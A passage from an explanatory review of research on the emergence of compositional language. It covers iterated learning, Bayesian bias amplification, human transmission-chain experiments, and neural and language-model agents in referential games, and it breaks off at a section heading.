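The compositional language's advantage depends on objects sharing values, as in Plotkin and Nowak's model. If every object has its own colour and its own shape, the compositional language survives no better than the holistic one. Smith and colleagues found the same effect when they held the number of objects constant and gave them so many attributes and values that few objects shared any values.

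The calculation also assumes an ideal learner that always works out which part of a message stands for which value. It leaves out degenerate languages, which would beat the other two because a learner needs only one example to acquire them.

### From random names to reusable parts

Brighton's calculation compares finished languages and doesn't show how one kind could turn into the other. Simon Kirby simulated the change in 2001 with 25 meanings and learners that inferred grammars from examples. Suppose that, by chance, the name for a red circle is "kato" and the name for a red square is "kami". A learner that looks for shared parts can conclude that "ka" means red. If it then has to name a red triangle it has never heard named, it will use "ka" again. The next learner then hears "ka" with three red objects instead of two, and over a few generations the coincidence becomes a rule.

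Learners in such a model find rules because the programmer gave them a procedure for doing so. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) point out in *An iterated learning model of language change* that this made it hard to tell what repeated transmission contributed.

Smith and colleagues used a simple neural network that could learn either whole names or their parts. It had a node for each whole or partial meaning, such as "red triangle" or "red anything", and for each whole or partial message. Each example strengthened the links between nodes that occurred together and weakened the links between a node that occurred and one that did not. To describe an object, the network tried every way of dividing the meaning and the message, and chose the combination with the strongest links.

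Each condition had 1,000 simulation runs. When learners heard the entire language, most of the final languages were holistic. When a bottleneck limited learners to about 40 per cent of the language, highly compositional languages were common after 50 generations, especially if the objects shared many values. However, the published results without a bottleneck come from worlds with few objects, and those with a bottleneck come from worlds with many, so the number of objects may account for some of the difference.

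In another line of models, each agent had a network that learned only to understand messages. To speak, the agent had to calculate how well every possible message fitted every possible meaning, which takes 65,536 calculations even when meanings and messages are only eight bits long. Children don't learn to talk this way, and Bunyan and colleagues removed the step by giving each learner one network for producing messages and another for understanding them.

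Learners that only practised producing the tutor's messages ended up sending the same message for every meaning. Bunyan and colleagues therefore had learners practise on their own as well. For each example from the tutor, the learner took 20 meanings, turned each into a message with its first network, and checked whether its second network could recover the meaning. After this change, languages became compositional, gave different meanings different messages, and passed almost unchanged to new learners.

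The best number of examples rose by about ten for every extra bit, although each extra bit doubles the number of meanings. As a share of all meanings, it fell from about a quarter with eight bits to about a fortieth with 12. Brighton's formula suggests a similar pattern, since a learner of a compositional language needs to hear each part but not every combination.

Bunyan and colleagues' eight-bit languages became compositional even when every learner saw all 256 messages. This contradicts Smith and colleagues' earlier claim that compositional language emerges only when learners hear part of the language. Learners in the early generations failed to master the full set, probably because the rehearsal is impossible to get right when a language uses one message for several meanings. They therefore still had gaps to fill.

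### Why frequent meanings can stay irregular

The most common verbs are often irregular, and the bottleneck may explain why. English speakers say "I research" and "we researched", for example, but "I am" and "we were". When Kirby gave the 25 meanings in his 2001 model unequal frequencies, the frequent ones kept short, irregular forms while the rest became regular.

Suppose the frequencies of 25 meanings follow Zipf's law and each learner hears 50 examples. The most common meaning makes up 26 per cent of what people say, so a learner is almost certain to hear its name and can memorise it. The rarest makes up 1 per cent, and a learner has only a 41 per cent chance of hearing it. An irregular name for the rarest meaning would almost certainly disappear within ten generations, but learners could work out a regular name even if they never heard it.

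De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, tested this idea in the model with private rehearsal, using 16-bit meanings. When frequencies followed Zipf's law, the language as a whole became compositional after about 30 generations, compared with 20 when all meanings were equally common. The most frequent meanings took longest, but even they became almost fully regular. One reason may be that all messages in this model have the same length, so an irregular form can't have the advantage of being short.

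De Ponte and colleagues then varied the frequency of individual bits instead of whole meanings. The most common bit was set to 1 in half of the training examples, the next in a quarter, and so on down to one in 32. Learners reliably learned the most common bits, but the proportion of messages that passed unchanged from tutor to learner stayed near zero. They conclude that unequal frequencies help structure to emerge only when they apply to units that learners can acquire as wholes.

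The test may explain much of this failure. It covered all 65,536 meanings equally. These contain eight 1s on average, while the training examples contained fewer than two. The test also counted a message as unchanged only if all 16 bits matched, so a learner that got each bit right 90 per cent of the time would reproduce only about 19 per cent of messages.

Another experiment suggests that the conclusion isn't general. In *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, Sevestre and Dupoux (2025) made the frequencies of each attribute's values follow Zipf's law in a reconstruction game with a million objects. Here the neural agents did develop a successful protocol. Topsim was about 0.28 for objects with common values and 0.38 for objects with rare ones. De Ponte and colleagues instead found that rarer meanings became less compositional when they applied unequal frequencies to small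 groups of bits. Sevestre and Dupoux's agents had far more practice, with about 16 million training examples for the sender, whereas each learner in the other model had a few hundred different ones.

With almost five times as much training, the gap between common and rare objects largely closed, and topsim fell overall. Sevestre and Dupoux conclude that frequency matters only because it determines how much an agent has heard about an object. An agent relies on the general pattern until it has had enough practice with an object to use a special name for it.

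### Does the bottleneck create structure or reveal a bias?

Bunyan and colleagues' networks developed compositional languages even without a bottleneck. With eight-bit meanings and messages, there are about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible one-to-one pairings, and only about ten million of them encode each bit of meaning in its own bit of the message. This kind of language must have been much easier for the networks to learn than almost any other. Perhaps iterated learning only brings out biases that learners already have.

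Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish made this objection precise in 2007, and Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews the debate that followed. They modelled learners who reason by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

Here h is a possible language and d is what the learner has heard. The prior, P(h), is how plausible the learner finds h before hearing anything, so it represents the learner's bias. P(d | h) is the probability that a speaker of h would produce d. The result, P(h | d), is how plausible the learner finds h after hearing d.

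Suppose each learner samples from these beliefs, so that a language with a 70 per cent probability has a 70 per cent chance of being the learner's choice. Now imagine many separate chains in which the languages happen to be distributed exactly as in the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts language h′ is

Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

where the sum runs over everything the learner might hear. The new generation's languages have the same distribution as the old one's. As long as learners can occasionally end up with any language, chains that start from anywhere else drift towards this distribution and then stay there. In the long run, the languages reflect the prior and nothing else.

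The number of examples each learner sees doesn't change where a chain ends up, though with a tight bottleneck the starting language loses its influence sooner. If people learn by sampling, the bottleneck reveals their existing bias without adding to it. Researchers can then use chains of learners to measure this bias. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, used iterated learning to connect people's habit of making language more regular with the biases behind it.

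In 2007 Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths instead considered learners who always choose the most probable language, and got a different result. To see why, suppose there are two languages, A and B. Speakers of A say "a" 90 per cent of the time and "b" 10 per cent of the time, and speakers of B do the reverse. Learners start with a slight bias towards A, giving it a prior probability of 60 per cent, and then hear two utterances.

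Learners who choose the more probable language will pick A unless they hear "b" twice. A learner taught by a speaker of A therefore switches to B 1 per cent of the time, while a learner taught by a speaker of B switches to A 19 per cent of the time. These movements balance when 95 per cent of people speak A, even though the prior probability of A was only 60 per cent. A prior of 51 or 90 per cent would give the same result. If learners sampled instead, the share of people speaking A would match the prior.

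Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths found this pattern with regular and irregular languages. The direction of the bias mattered, but its strength made no difference, and languages became more regular when learners had less data. For learners of this kind, the bottleneck therefore turns a weak preference into a nearly universal feature. Kirby reports that in most later Bayesian models, including some with larger populations, the final languages reflect the learners' bias without matching it exactly.

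When amplification gives a weak bias the same effect as a strong one, natural selection no longer maintains the strong one. Bill Thompson, Kirby and Kenny Smith simulated populations in which learners inherited their bias. One population started with no preference between two types of language, and another started out able to learn only one type. Both ended with a very weak bias, even though nearly everyone spoke the same type. This argument doesn't apply to learners who sample, since the strength of their bias shows directly in their languages.

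Which way people learn therefore matters, but learners are biased either way. *Learning biases and language evolution* attributes compositional structure to both learners' limited data and their biases. This seems right, because a bottleneck can't lead learners to a pattern they are unable to notice. But the bias need not favour compositional language specifically. Kirby proposes a general preference for simplicity, which people would bring to any kind of learning. That raises a different problem, because the simplest language is degenerate.

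### Chains of people

*Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) reports the first experiments of this kind with people. Participants learned an "alien language" for 27 scenes, each showing one of three shapes, in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. There were four chains of ten people, and the first person in each chain learned from random strings of syllables. Each person studied the words for about half of the scenes and then had to name all 27. Their answers became the next person's language, with a new selection of scenes withheld.

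The researchers expected the languages to become compositional. Instead, the languages lost most of their words, which made them easier to learn and let later participants correctly name scenes they had not studied. One language ended with two words for the 27 scenes, and another with five, which mainly distinguished how the shapes moved. The remaining words divided up the scenes systematically, so a learner could guess the word for a new scene, but a listener often couldn't tell which scene the speaker meant.

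In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues added a filter. When a participant used the same word for several scenes, the next person was taught it for only one of them, chosen at random. Participants didn't know about the filter. A word could no longer spread by covering many scenes, and the languages developed parts for colour, shape and movement. The two experiments suggest that a bottleneck leads people to a language that is easy to learn, but that this language will be compositional only if something also stops one word from standing for many meanings.

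An experimenter's filter is a poor model of what happens in real languages. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced the filter with communication. Two people learned the same language for 12 scenes, combining three shapes with four textures, and then took turns naming a scene for the other to pick out. The next pair learned from the last words that one of them had used. In another condition, the same two people stayed for the whole experiment, with no new learners.

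The chains of pairs developed compositional languages, in which the beginning of a word might give the shape and the ending the texture. The fixed pairs kept largely holistic languages. Kirby concludes that compositional structure requires both new learners, who keep a language simple, and communication, which keeps it expressive.

The comparison was not entirely even, because everyone began with random words that already gave each scene its own name. The fixed pairs therefore had a working language from the start and little reason to change it. Kirby acknowledges that a random first language is an awkward starting point. Raviv and colleagues' groups had to make up words for a growing set of scenes, and they developed structure without new generations. New learners are therefore one source of the pressure towards simplicity, and changing partners or a growing set of things to name may be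 others.

Participants also already spoke a compositional language and might have copied its design. Kirby and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model in which objects had two attributes with two possible values each, and messages were two symbols long, drawn from an alphabet of two. Learners preferred languages with short grammars. A degenerate language has the shortest grammar, a holistic one has the longest, and a compositional one falls in between. When communicating, speakers also avoided messages that would leave the listener unsure which object they meant.

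The model gave the same three results as the experiments. With new learners but no communication, languages became degenerate. With communication but no new learners, each object ended up with its own unrelated name. With both, languages became compositional. This shows that a preference for simplicity is enough to produce the pattern, although participants in the experiments may still have drawn on the languages they already spoke.

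The preference is also not entirely neutral, because the researchers' choice of grammars determined which regularities would count as simple. As the comparison of measures showed, every one-to-one code in a world of four objects follows a rule. The model still treats a code as holistic if one of its symbols marks whether the two attributes match, because its grammars build messages by joining words for the attributes and have no short way to write "same" or "different".

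Experiments with gestures can avoid both the random starting language and the influence of participants' own words. Kenny Smith and others asked hearing people who knew no sign language to act out 16 animations of a ball, each combining one of four paths, such as a circle, with one of four kinds of motion, such as spinning. Nearly everyone showed both at once, for example by spinning a hand while moving it in a circle. New participants learned these gestures, and later participants learned from them. In some chains of learners, people began to make one gesture for the kind of motion and then another for the path, and reused each across several animations.

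A similar change took place in Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after schools first brought them together. Signers in the second and third groups to enter the community separated motion and path in the same way. This supports the idea that learners introduce such divisions, but learning was not the only pressure on the schoolchildren, who were also communicating with one another in a growing community.

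Later experiments have repeated the main finding that artificial languages become easier to learn as they pass along a chain of learners. Galke and colleagues cite several, including one that Clay Beckner and others ran online in 2017. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that structured languages still developed when the set of meanings was open-ended, with no categories set in advance. Saldana, Kirby and colleagues, in *Compositional hierarchical structure evolves through cultural transmission*, extended the method to languages whose phrases contain smaller phrases.

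### Memory without missing examples

In the language experiments, participants saw only half of the examples and forgot some of those, so the two effects are hard to separate. A drawing experiment by Mónica Tamariz and Kirby isolates memory, because every participant saw the whole of an abstract drawing before reproducing it for the next person. In some chains the original stayed in view, and in others the researchers removed it before the participant began to draw. When people worked from memory, the drawings became simpler over the generations, which the researchers confirmed by measuring how far a computer could compress the image files. When the original stayed in view, the drawings changed but ended up as complex as they began.

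Hannah Cornish, Kenny Smith and Kirby found that memory can also lead people to reuse parts. Participants watched each sequence of coloured lights on a touch screen and immediately tried to repeat it, so nobody had to generalise to sequences they hadn't seen. The first person in each chain received 60 random sequences of 12 lights, and each later person received the previous person's attempts.

The sequences became easier to repeat, partly because they came to share the same chunks. New participants made more mistakes with a set drawn from several chains than with a set from one chain, which suggests that a chunk learned from one sequence helped them with the next. The task looked like 60 separate memory tests, so participants had no obvious reason to treat the sequences as a system.

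Cornish, Rick Dale and others followed this in 2017 with *Sequence memory constraints give rise to language-like structure through iterated learning*. Participants studied a set of sequences and later recalled them, and each person's recalled sequences became the next person's set. Structure again built up along the chains, and the reuse of chunks came to resemble patterns in samples of real language.

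These experiments give the clearest evidence that limited memory can produce reusable parts when learners have seen every item. But the sequences had no meanings, so the experiments don't show that people would give a reused chunk the same meaning each time.

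## Do neural agents' languages become compositional when learners are replaced?

To replace a neural agent, researchers reset its weights to random values, so it has to learn the language from scratch. Replacement has usually raised topsim, slightly in some experiments and a great deal in others. In the few experiments that tested held-out combinations, it often improved accuracy on them too, though this depended on which agent the researchers replaced and how often.

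### New receivers for the same sender

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) kept one sender but repeatedly replaced its receiver. They expected that having to teach its language to each new receiver would lead the sender to use one that is easy to teach.

Li and Bowling used 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The sender described each object in two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the receiver had to pick it out from five candidates. In one condition, a new receiver arrived every 6,000 training steps, so the sender taught 50 in total. In the other, a single receiver stayed for all 300,000 steps. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

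The agents succeeded about 97 per cent of the time in both conditions. Topsim rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. Li and Bowling also froze the senders at different stages and trained new receivers on their languages. With replacement, the languages became easier to learn as training went on, whereas without it they became harder.

The average gain was small, but some languages were very regular. In one with a topsim of 0.97, each colour had its own first symbol and each shape its own second symbol, except that the yellow circle was "ga" instead of "gc". Without replacement, the highest topsim was 0.83.

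Li and Bowling expected a group of receivers at different stages of learning to work even better, but with ten receivers, replaced one at a time, topsim stayed at about 0.56. When all ten were new at once, it rose to 0.59 again. The difference probably arose because the sender earned a small bonus for varying its messages. When its only receiver is new, success drops to chance, 20 per cent, so the sender loses little by trying different messages. When one receiver in ten is new, success drops only to about 82 per cent, so the sender does better to keep its language. With half the bonus, replacement made too little difference to detect. Replacement therefore seems to work here partly by disrupting the sender's established language. Gradual replacement did help in Cogswell and colleagues' populations, but they replaced senders as well as receivers.

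### New senders that learn from old ones

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced the sender as well. Each new sender learned from the one before, as in the chains of people. The objects had two attributes with eight values each, giving 64 combinations. Each generation went through three phases.

In the learning phase, a new sender trains for a limited time on pairs of objects and messages produced by its predecessor. A new receiver then trains to interpret this sender's messages while the sender's weights stay fixed. In the interacting phase, the two play a referential game and both learn from their successes. In the transmitting phase, the sender names the objects, and the resulting pairs become the training data for the next sender.

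The sender names all the objects, so the bottleneck is training time, not missing examples. Ren and colleagues found that a new sender learning an irregular language picks up its regularities first, so for a while the sender's language is more compositional than the one it is learning. With more training, the sender also learns the exceptions, and its topsim falls to its predecessor's level. If training stops early, the language keeps some of the extra regularity, and the next generation can add to it.

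Topsim depended strongly on how long each sender trained. With 100 rounds per sender, it averaged 0.20 over the last ten of 80 generations, and the agents mostly failed at the game. It rose to 0.94 with 2,000 rounds and fell to 0.84 with 8,000. Agents that were never replaced had a topsim of about 0.3.

The interacting phase keeps the language from becoming degenerate, as communication did in the experiments with people. Ren and colleagues tested this by taking more than half of each new sender's training data from a degenerate language. Topsim and accuracy on new objects still ended much higher than when agents were not replaced.

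The table shows accuracy on held-out objects. In every condition, the agents succeeded with more than 94 per cent of the training objects.

| Agents replaced | 8 objects held out | 16 held out | 32 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Receiver only | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Sender only | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 76% | 56% |

These scores are high for such a small world. Agents here trained on only 56 objects and could describe most of the other eight. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents failed on new combinations after training on 90 objects, although they had the harder task of reconstructing each object.

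Replacing the receiver alone gave no clear benefit. This is a reason to doubt that the small rise in topsim in Li and Bowling's experiment would have helped their agents with new combinations, which the experiment did not test. Ren and colleagues also found that if the receiver skipped its practice and started completely untrained, the sender's topsim began to fall as soon as the two played.

Topsim and accuracy on new objects had a correlation of 0.93 across Ren and colleagues' runs. However, the runs varied in how long the agents trained before playing, and a poorly chosen training length lowers both scores. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that compositional structure caused the better accuracy.

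Replacing learners was enough to produce a good deal of structure even when Ren and colleagues gave agents a large vocabulary, although the languages were less regular than with a smaller one. With 72 symbols, senders could have named each of the 64 objects with one symbol, but their two-symbol messages still reached a topsim of 0.79, and accuracy on new objects reached 83 per cent. These results bear on Bailey and colleagues' view that compositionality requires a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings.

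### Are compositional languages easier to learn?

Replacement can favour compositional languages only if new agents learn them more easily. Li and Bowling tested whether they do by writing one compositional language and shuffling its messages to make 100 irregular ones. New receivers learned the compositional language much faster.

Chaabouni and colleagues tested it in 2020 on languages that agents had invented. The objects had two attributes, each with 100 possible values, and the study used pairs of agents that were at least 80 per cent accurate on new combinations. The researchers froze each sender, trained new receivers on its messages, and correlated the language's compositionality with how quickly the receivers learned and how well they generalised. The table gives the range of correlations for posdis, bosdis and topsim, with three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100.

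| New receiver | Correlation with learning speed | Correlation with accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, same size as the original | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Recurrent, with a tenth as many units | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Feed-forward | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

All these languages had worked well for the agents that invented them, so the differences appeared only when a new agent had to learn the languages. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that compositional structure may arise by chance and then survive because it is easy to pass on. Ease of learning also seems to depend partly on the learner, since the correlations were much weaker for the feed-forward receiver, which takes in the whole message at once instead of symbol by symbol.

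*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) compares neural networks with 100 people who had already learned one of ten languages, ten people per language. Groups of people had invented these languages in Raviv and colleagues' experiments. Each language had words for 23 scenes of a moving shape, and topsim ranged from 0.09 to 0.85 across the languages. Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 small recurrent networks on the languages and gave the word lists to GPT-3.5, a large language model, as examples to continue.

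All three kinds of learner named new scenes more systematically, and agreed more closely with people, when the language was more compositional. In one fairly regular language, for example, people mostly called a new scene "muif-i", and a network called it "muif-a". When a language had little structure, the learners' guesses for new scenes had little in common.

With enough training, the networks learned every language well, and the advantage of compositional languages shrank for memorising known words but grew for naming new scenes. A compositional language therefore helps even a learner that can memorise all the words, which fits the finding that large networks often generalise even when they could memorise instead.

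The score for systematic naming somewhat favours regular languages, because it measures whether similar scenes get similar names. A learner that faithfully copies an irregular language will score low, and such a language has no correct name for a new scene. Agreement between separate learners is better evidence. Early in training, the networks often did best with moderately structured languages, perhaps because these used the same word for different scenes. One language, for instance, marked diagonal movement but not its direction. This supports the theory that learners alone would push a language towards degeneracy.

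### How examples reinforce one another

Ren and colleagues explain the difference in learning speed by the way gradient training spreads from one example to others. When a network trains on object x, its output for another object x′ also changes, by about

Δf(x′) ≈ η K(x′, x) g(x)

Here η is the step size, g(x) is the correction needed for x, and K measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights. In a very simple sender with one weight for each link between an attribute value and a symbol, K is the number of values the two objects share. Training on a red circle then changes the output for a red square half as much as it changes the output for the red circle, and doesn't change the output for a green square.

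Suppose this sender is learning the first symbol for each of the nine coloured shapes, and starts by giving a, b and c a probability of one third each. Training on an object whose message starts with "a" raises the weights from its colour and shape to "a" by 2/3 of a step. Training on an object whose message starts with another symbol lowers the weights from that object's colour and shape to "a" by 1/3 of a step.

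In the compositional protocol, all three red objects start with "a", so the weight from red to "a" rises by 3 × 2/3 = 2. The messages for the three circles start with "a", "b" and "c", so the weight from circle to "a" changes by 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The sender learns that "a" means red, whatever the shape.

In the holistic protocol, every colour and every shape occurs once with each first symbol, so the changes to each weight add up to 0 and this sender can't learn the first symbols. A larger network can learn them by developing units that respond to particular combinations, such as red with circle, but learning one object helps it less in learning another.

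*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) develops this explanation as "force analysis", building on a 2024 paper by Ren and Sutherland that also develops it. The work links learning speed to description length. Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes compositional mappings from other one-to-one mappings, which mutual information can't do, and gradient training tends to learn the simpler mappings faster. This would bias networks towards short descriptions even when they have plenty of storage. The bias may be too weak to determine which protocol a single pair invents, but repeated replacement can amplify it. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* extends the idea to networks that only compute weighted sums.

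In the example, the compositional protocol was easy because the sender's input listed colour and shape separately. In Ren and colleagues' own example of a holistic language, as in the comparing code, one symbol gives the shape and another depends on whether colour and shape match in a certain way. A network that receives colour and shape separately has to work out the match before it can use the rule.

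An earlier experiment shows that whether replacement works can depend on the form of the input. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents had to communicate the numbers of two kinds of object. Over the generations, their languages became compositional when the input joined separate codes for the two numbers and largely compositional when it was an image, but not when it was what the researchers called a "bag" of objects.

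Networks and people may also find different languages easy. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) describes languages that networks learn easily, although people don't recognise them as compositional and they score low on the usual measures. It also describes a language that people can understand but the networks couldn't learn. Kharitonov and Baroni found that changing the receiver's task could reverse which language it learned faster. Replacing learners should therefore favour languages that are easy for the particular network, input and task, and people would often, but not always, call these languages compositional.

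### When a receiver knows its sender too well

The other explanation is that a receiver paired with one sender for a long time overfits, meaning it adapts to details of the training messages that don't carry over to new objects. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) made this precise by splitting the agents' loss, the penalty they try to reduce, into two parts.

Let π(m | x) be the probability that the sender sends message m for object x, and ρ(x | m) the probability that the receiver then gives to x. In a reconstruction game, both agents try to reduce

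L = −E[log ρ(x | m)]

where E is the average over objects and messages. For any given sender, the best possible receiver follows Bayes' rule:

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σₓ′ p(x′) π(m | x′)

Here p(x) is how often object x occurs. Adding and subtracting log ρ* splits the loss in two:

L = −E[log ρ*(x | m)] + E[log( ρ*(x | m) / ρ(x | m) )]

The left-hand part, the information loss, equals H(X | M), the uncertainty about the object that an ideal receiver still has after seeing the message. It is zero if every message identifies one object. The right-hand part, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual receiver falls short of the ideal one, and is zero only if the two receivers match.

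Suppose the sender uses "aa" equally often for a red circle and a red square. An ideal receiver gives each a probability of 50 per cent, so the information loss for this message is 1 bit. If the actual receiver gives the circle 90 per cent and the square 10 per cent, the average loss is 1.74 bits, and the extra 0.74 bits are co-adaptation loss.

With an ideal receiver, the sender would only have to avoid ambiguous messages, so a holistic protocol would work as well as a compositional one. The sender gains from using easily learned messages only while its receiver is still imperfect. This advantage disappears once the receiver has been trained thoroughly on a fixed set of objects, because it can then decode any message it has practised.

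Rita and colleagues measured both parts in a world of a million objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. The agents trained on 4,000 objects and sent messages of up to ten symbols. To estimate the information loss, they froze the sender and trained an extra receiver on its messages as well as they could. The rest of the original receiver's loss was co-adaptation loss.

With ordinary training, the information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training and test objects, so the sender's messages were unambiguous even for objects it had never described. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on the test objects, so the receiver's knowledge of the code did not carry over to new objects.

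The researchers then limited how well the receiver could adapt. After every update to the sender, they reset the receiver and retrained it, either for a fixed number of steps or until its accuracy on a separate set of objects stopped improving (early stopping). Results were best with 50 to 250 steps. With fewer, the agents did poorly on all objects, and with more, they mastered the training objects but generalised badly.

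Resetting the receiver so often takes a lot of compute, so Rita and colleagues also tried less compute-intensive ways to stop a receiver from overfitting. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay keeps the weights small. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. The table shows how many attribute values of new objects a newly trained receiver got right, which tests the sender's language rather than what the original receiver had learned.

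| Treatment of the receiver | Attribute values right on new objects | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58% | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 64% | 0.24 |
| No layer normalisation | 70% | 0.24 |
| Weight decay | 72% | 0.25 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 |
| Reset, with early stopping | 95% | 0.39 |
| Reset, with the best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

The gain is larger for whole objects than for single attributes. If errors on the six attributes were independent, the receiver would get all six right about 4 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 74 per cent after resets with early stopping. Weight decay without layer normalisation also brought a large improvement, so new learners aren't essential. The benefit comes from keeping the receiver from overfitting, and replacement was the most effective method Rita and colleagues tried. The same treatments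 helped less when applied to the sender.

When Rita and colleagues varied the receiver's training time, topsim and accuracy rose and fell together. They think this may explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found no relation between compositionality and generalisation in 2020. On their account, ordinary training leaves all the receivers overfitted, so the languages cover too narrow a range to show a relation. This is plausible, but topsim reached only 0.42. Resets also improved accuracy in referential games with photographs. With a hundredth of the usual training images, accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent on CelebA and from 51 to 64 per cent on ImageNet, but without a corresponding rise in topsim.

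Rita and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Ren and colleagues, who found that new receivers helped little unless the sender was also new. The results probably differ because Ren and colleagues replaced the receiver only once per generation, which gave the new receiver thousands of rounds to adapt to its sender, while Rita and colleagues reset it after every update. Bailey and colleagues' conclusion that resetting or regularising receivers is effective should therefore be limited to cases where the receiver doesn't have time to overfit between resets.

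The two explanations also complement each other. A partly trained receiver has mostly learned the patterns that many examples support and few of the exceptions, so it rewards the sender for following those patterns. This reward favours compositional messages because examples reinforce one another, and it disappears in a long partnership because the receiver overfits.

### Images and larger groups

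Recent work has tried to strengthen the effect of replacement. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) introduces CELEBI, a framework that adds three mechanisms to an image reconstruction game. The images come from Shapes3D, which shows objects in a room and has six attributes, and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm handling objects and has seven. The test images contain new combinations of familiar attribute values.

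With progressive decoding, the receiver has to draw a picture after every symbol, which rewards the sender for conveying information early in the message. With final-state imitation, a new sender learns to make the old receiver produce the same final picture as its predecessor did, but doesn't have to copy its predecessor's messages. Pairwise distance maximisation rewards the new sender for making its messages different from one another.

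In the table, useful length is the number of symbols the receiver needs before its picture is close enough to the original. The error is the average squared difference between the final picture and the original.

| Training | Shapes3D: topsim | Useful length | Error | MPI3D: topsim | Useful length | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.244 | 10.0 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 9.3 | 0.015 |
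| Progressive decoding only | 0.270 | 7.5 | 0.238 | 0.137 | 6.6 | 0.015 |
| New senders copy messages | 0.257 | 9.9 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 9.7 | 0.016 |
| Final-state imitation | 0.283 | 10.0 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 9.7 | 0.020 |
| All three mechanisms | 0.292 | 7.0 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 9.0 | 0.020 |

Progressive decoding mainly shortened the useful part of the message. Final-state imitation raised topsim on both datasets, but on MPI3D it also made the pictures less accurate. It is harder to judge how much pairwise distance maximisation contributed, because the main comparison has no version with only the other two mechanisms. It gave higher topsim than another method of keeping messages diverse, which scored 0.256 on Shapes3D and 0.147 on MPI3D.

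All these differences are small, and the languages remained far from a topsim of 1. Ordinary replacement, where new senders copy messages, raised topsim by only 0.013 and 0.002. Ren and colleagues' much larger gains came from a world of 64 objects with the attributes already separated, and they don't seem to carry over easily to images. Elberg and colleagues did find that a small network could recover 45 per cent of the categorical attributes from their agents' messages on Shapes3D, compared with 34 per cent from an earlier system's messages. On MPI3D, the difference was about one percentage point.

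*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* studies how a language spreads within a group. Its agents take turns as sender and receiver, and each receiver also learns to imitate the sender. In a group of ten describing CelebA portraits, two agents shown the same portrait chose the same symbol 83 per cent of the time. When half the agents only sent and half only received, agreement fell to 14 per cent. The agents still succeeded in 89 per cent of rounds because the receivers had learned each sender's own language.

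The researchers then added a new agent to groups of 100 agents that had learned a game with colours. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions on average to understand the least uniform languages and fewer than 5,000 for the most uniform. In the more uniform languages, it had fewer symbols to learn and the other agents used them more consistently.

These one-symbol languages couldn't be compositional, but they show that a language can become easier to learn without developing parts, simply because its speakers agree on how to use it. In the portrait game, one symbol went with a set of features including smiling, being young and having blond hair. Ease of learning therefore favours compositional structure only when messages are long enough to have parts and there are enough meanings to make reusing those parts worthwhile.

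### Higher topsim without better generalisation

Some experiments on replacement report topsim but not accuracy on held-out combinations, and one can rise while the other falls. *TexRel* (Perkins, 2021) found this in a game without replacement that used pictures of coloured and textured squares. The sender described a concept, such as a set of colours, and the receiver judged which pictures fitted it. As the number of possible colours and textures increased, topsim fell, but accuracy on objects held out from training rose.

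Perkins expected the languages to become more compositional when agents had to remember more meanings, and suspects that the measure, topsim, is at fault. If a concept consists of one colour, all concepts are equally far apart. Any variation in the distances between their messages then lowers topsim, even though the sender has no parts to combine. The rise in accuracy fits Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that agents generalise better when they train on a greater variety of objects.

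The opposite also happened when agents that described sets of three colours trained on extra tasks with textures. Their average topsim on new objects rose from 0.33 to about 0.5, while their accuracy on those objects fell from 66 to 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Topsim varied a lot between runs, so this result is only suggestive. Still, rises in topsim as small as those in Li and Bowling's experiment, or in most of the CELEBI comparisons, do not show that agents have become better at describing new combinations.

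## Do language-model agents invent compositional codes when their memory is limited?

The neural agents described so far start with random weights and change them as they play. Experimenters who use large language models usually leave the weights fixed, so the model, which has already learned from enormous amounts of text, can adapt to the game only through its context, the text it receives with each request. If the experimenter leaves a past round out of the context, the agent has no record of it. Memory is therefore easier to control than in a small network, where forgetting depends on the weights.

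Language-model agents have also already learned compositional languages, so experiments on them, like those on people, can show when they use such a language but not how the ability arose. Comparisons between conditions are still useful because the model has the same prior knowledge in each. Failures are useful too, because if an agent that knows English still gives every object an arbitrary name, its prior knowledge and the pressure in that game were not enough to produce a compositional code. Cooper and Cooper (2026) bar pretrained language models from their benchmark in *Math Takes Two* because they want to study how symbols arise from nothing.

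### Five kinds of memory

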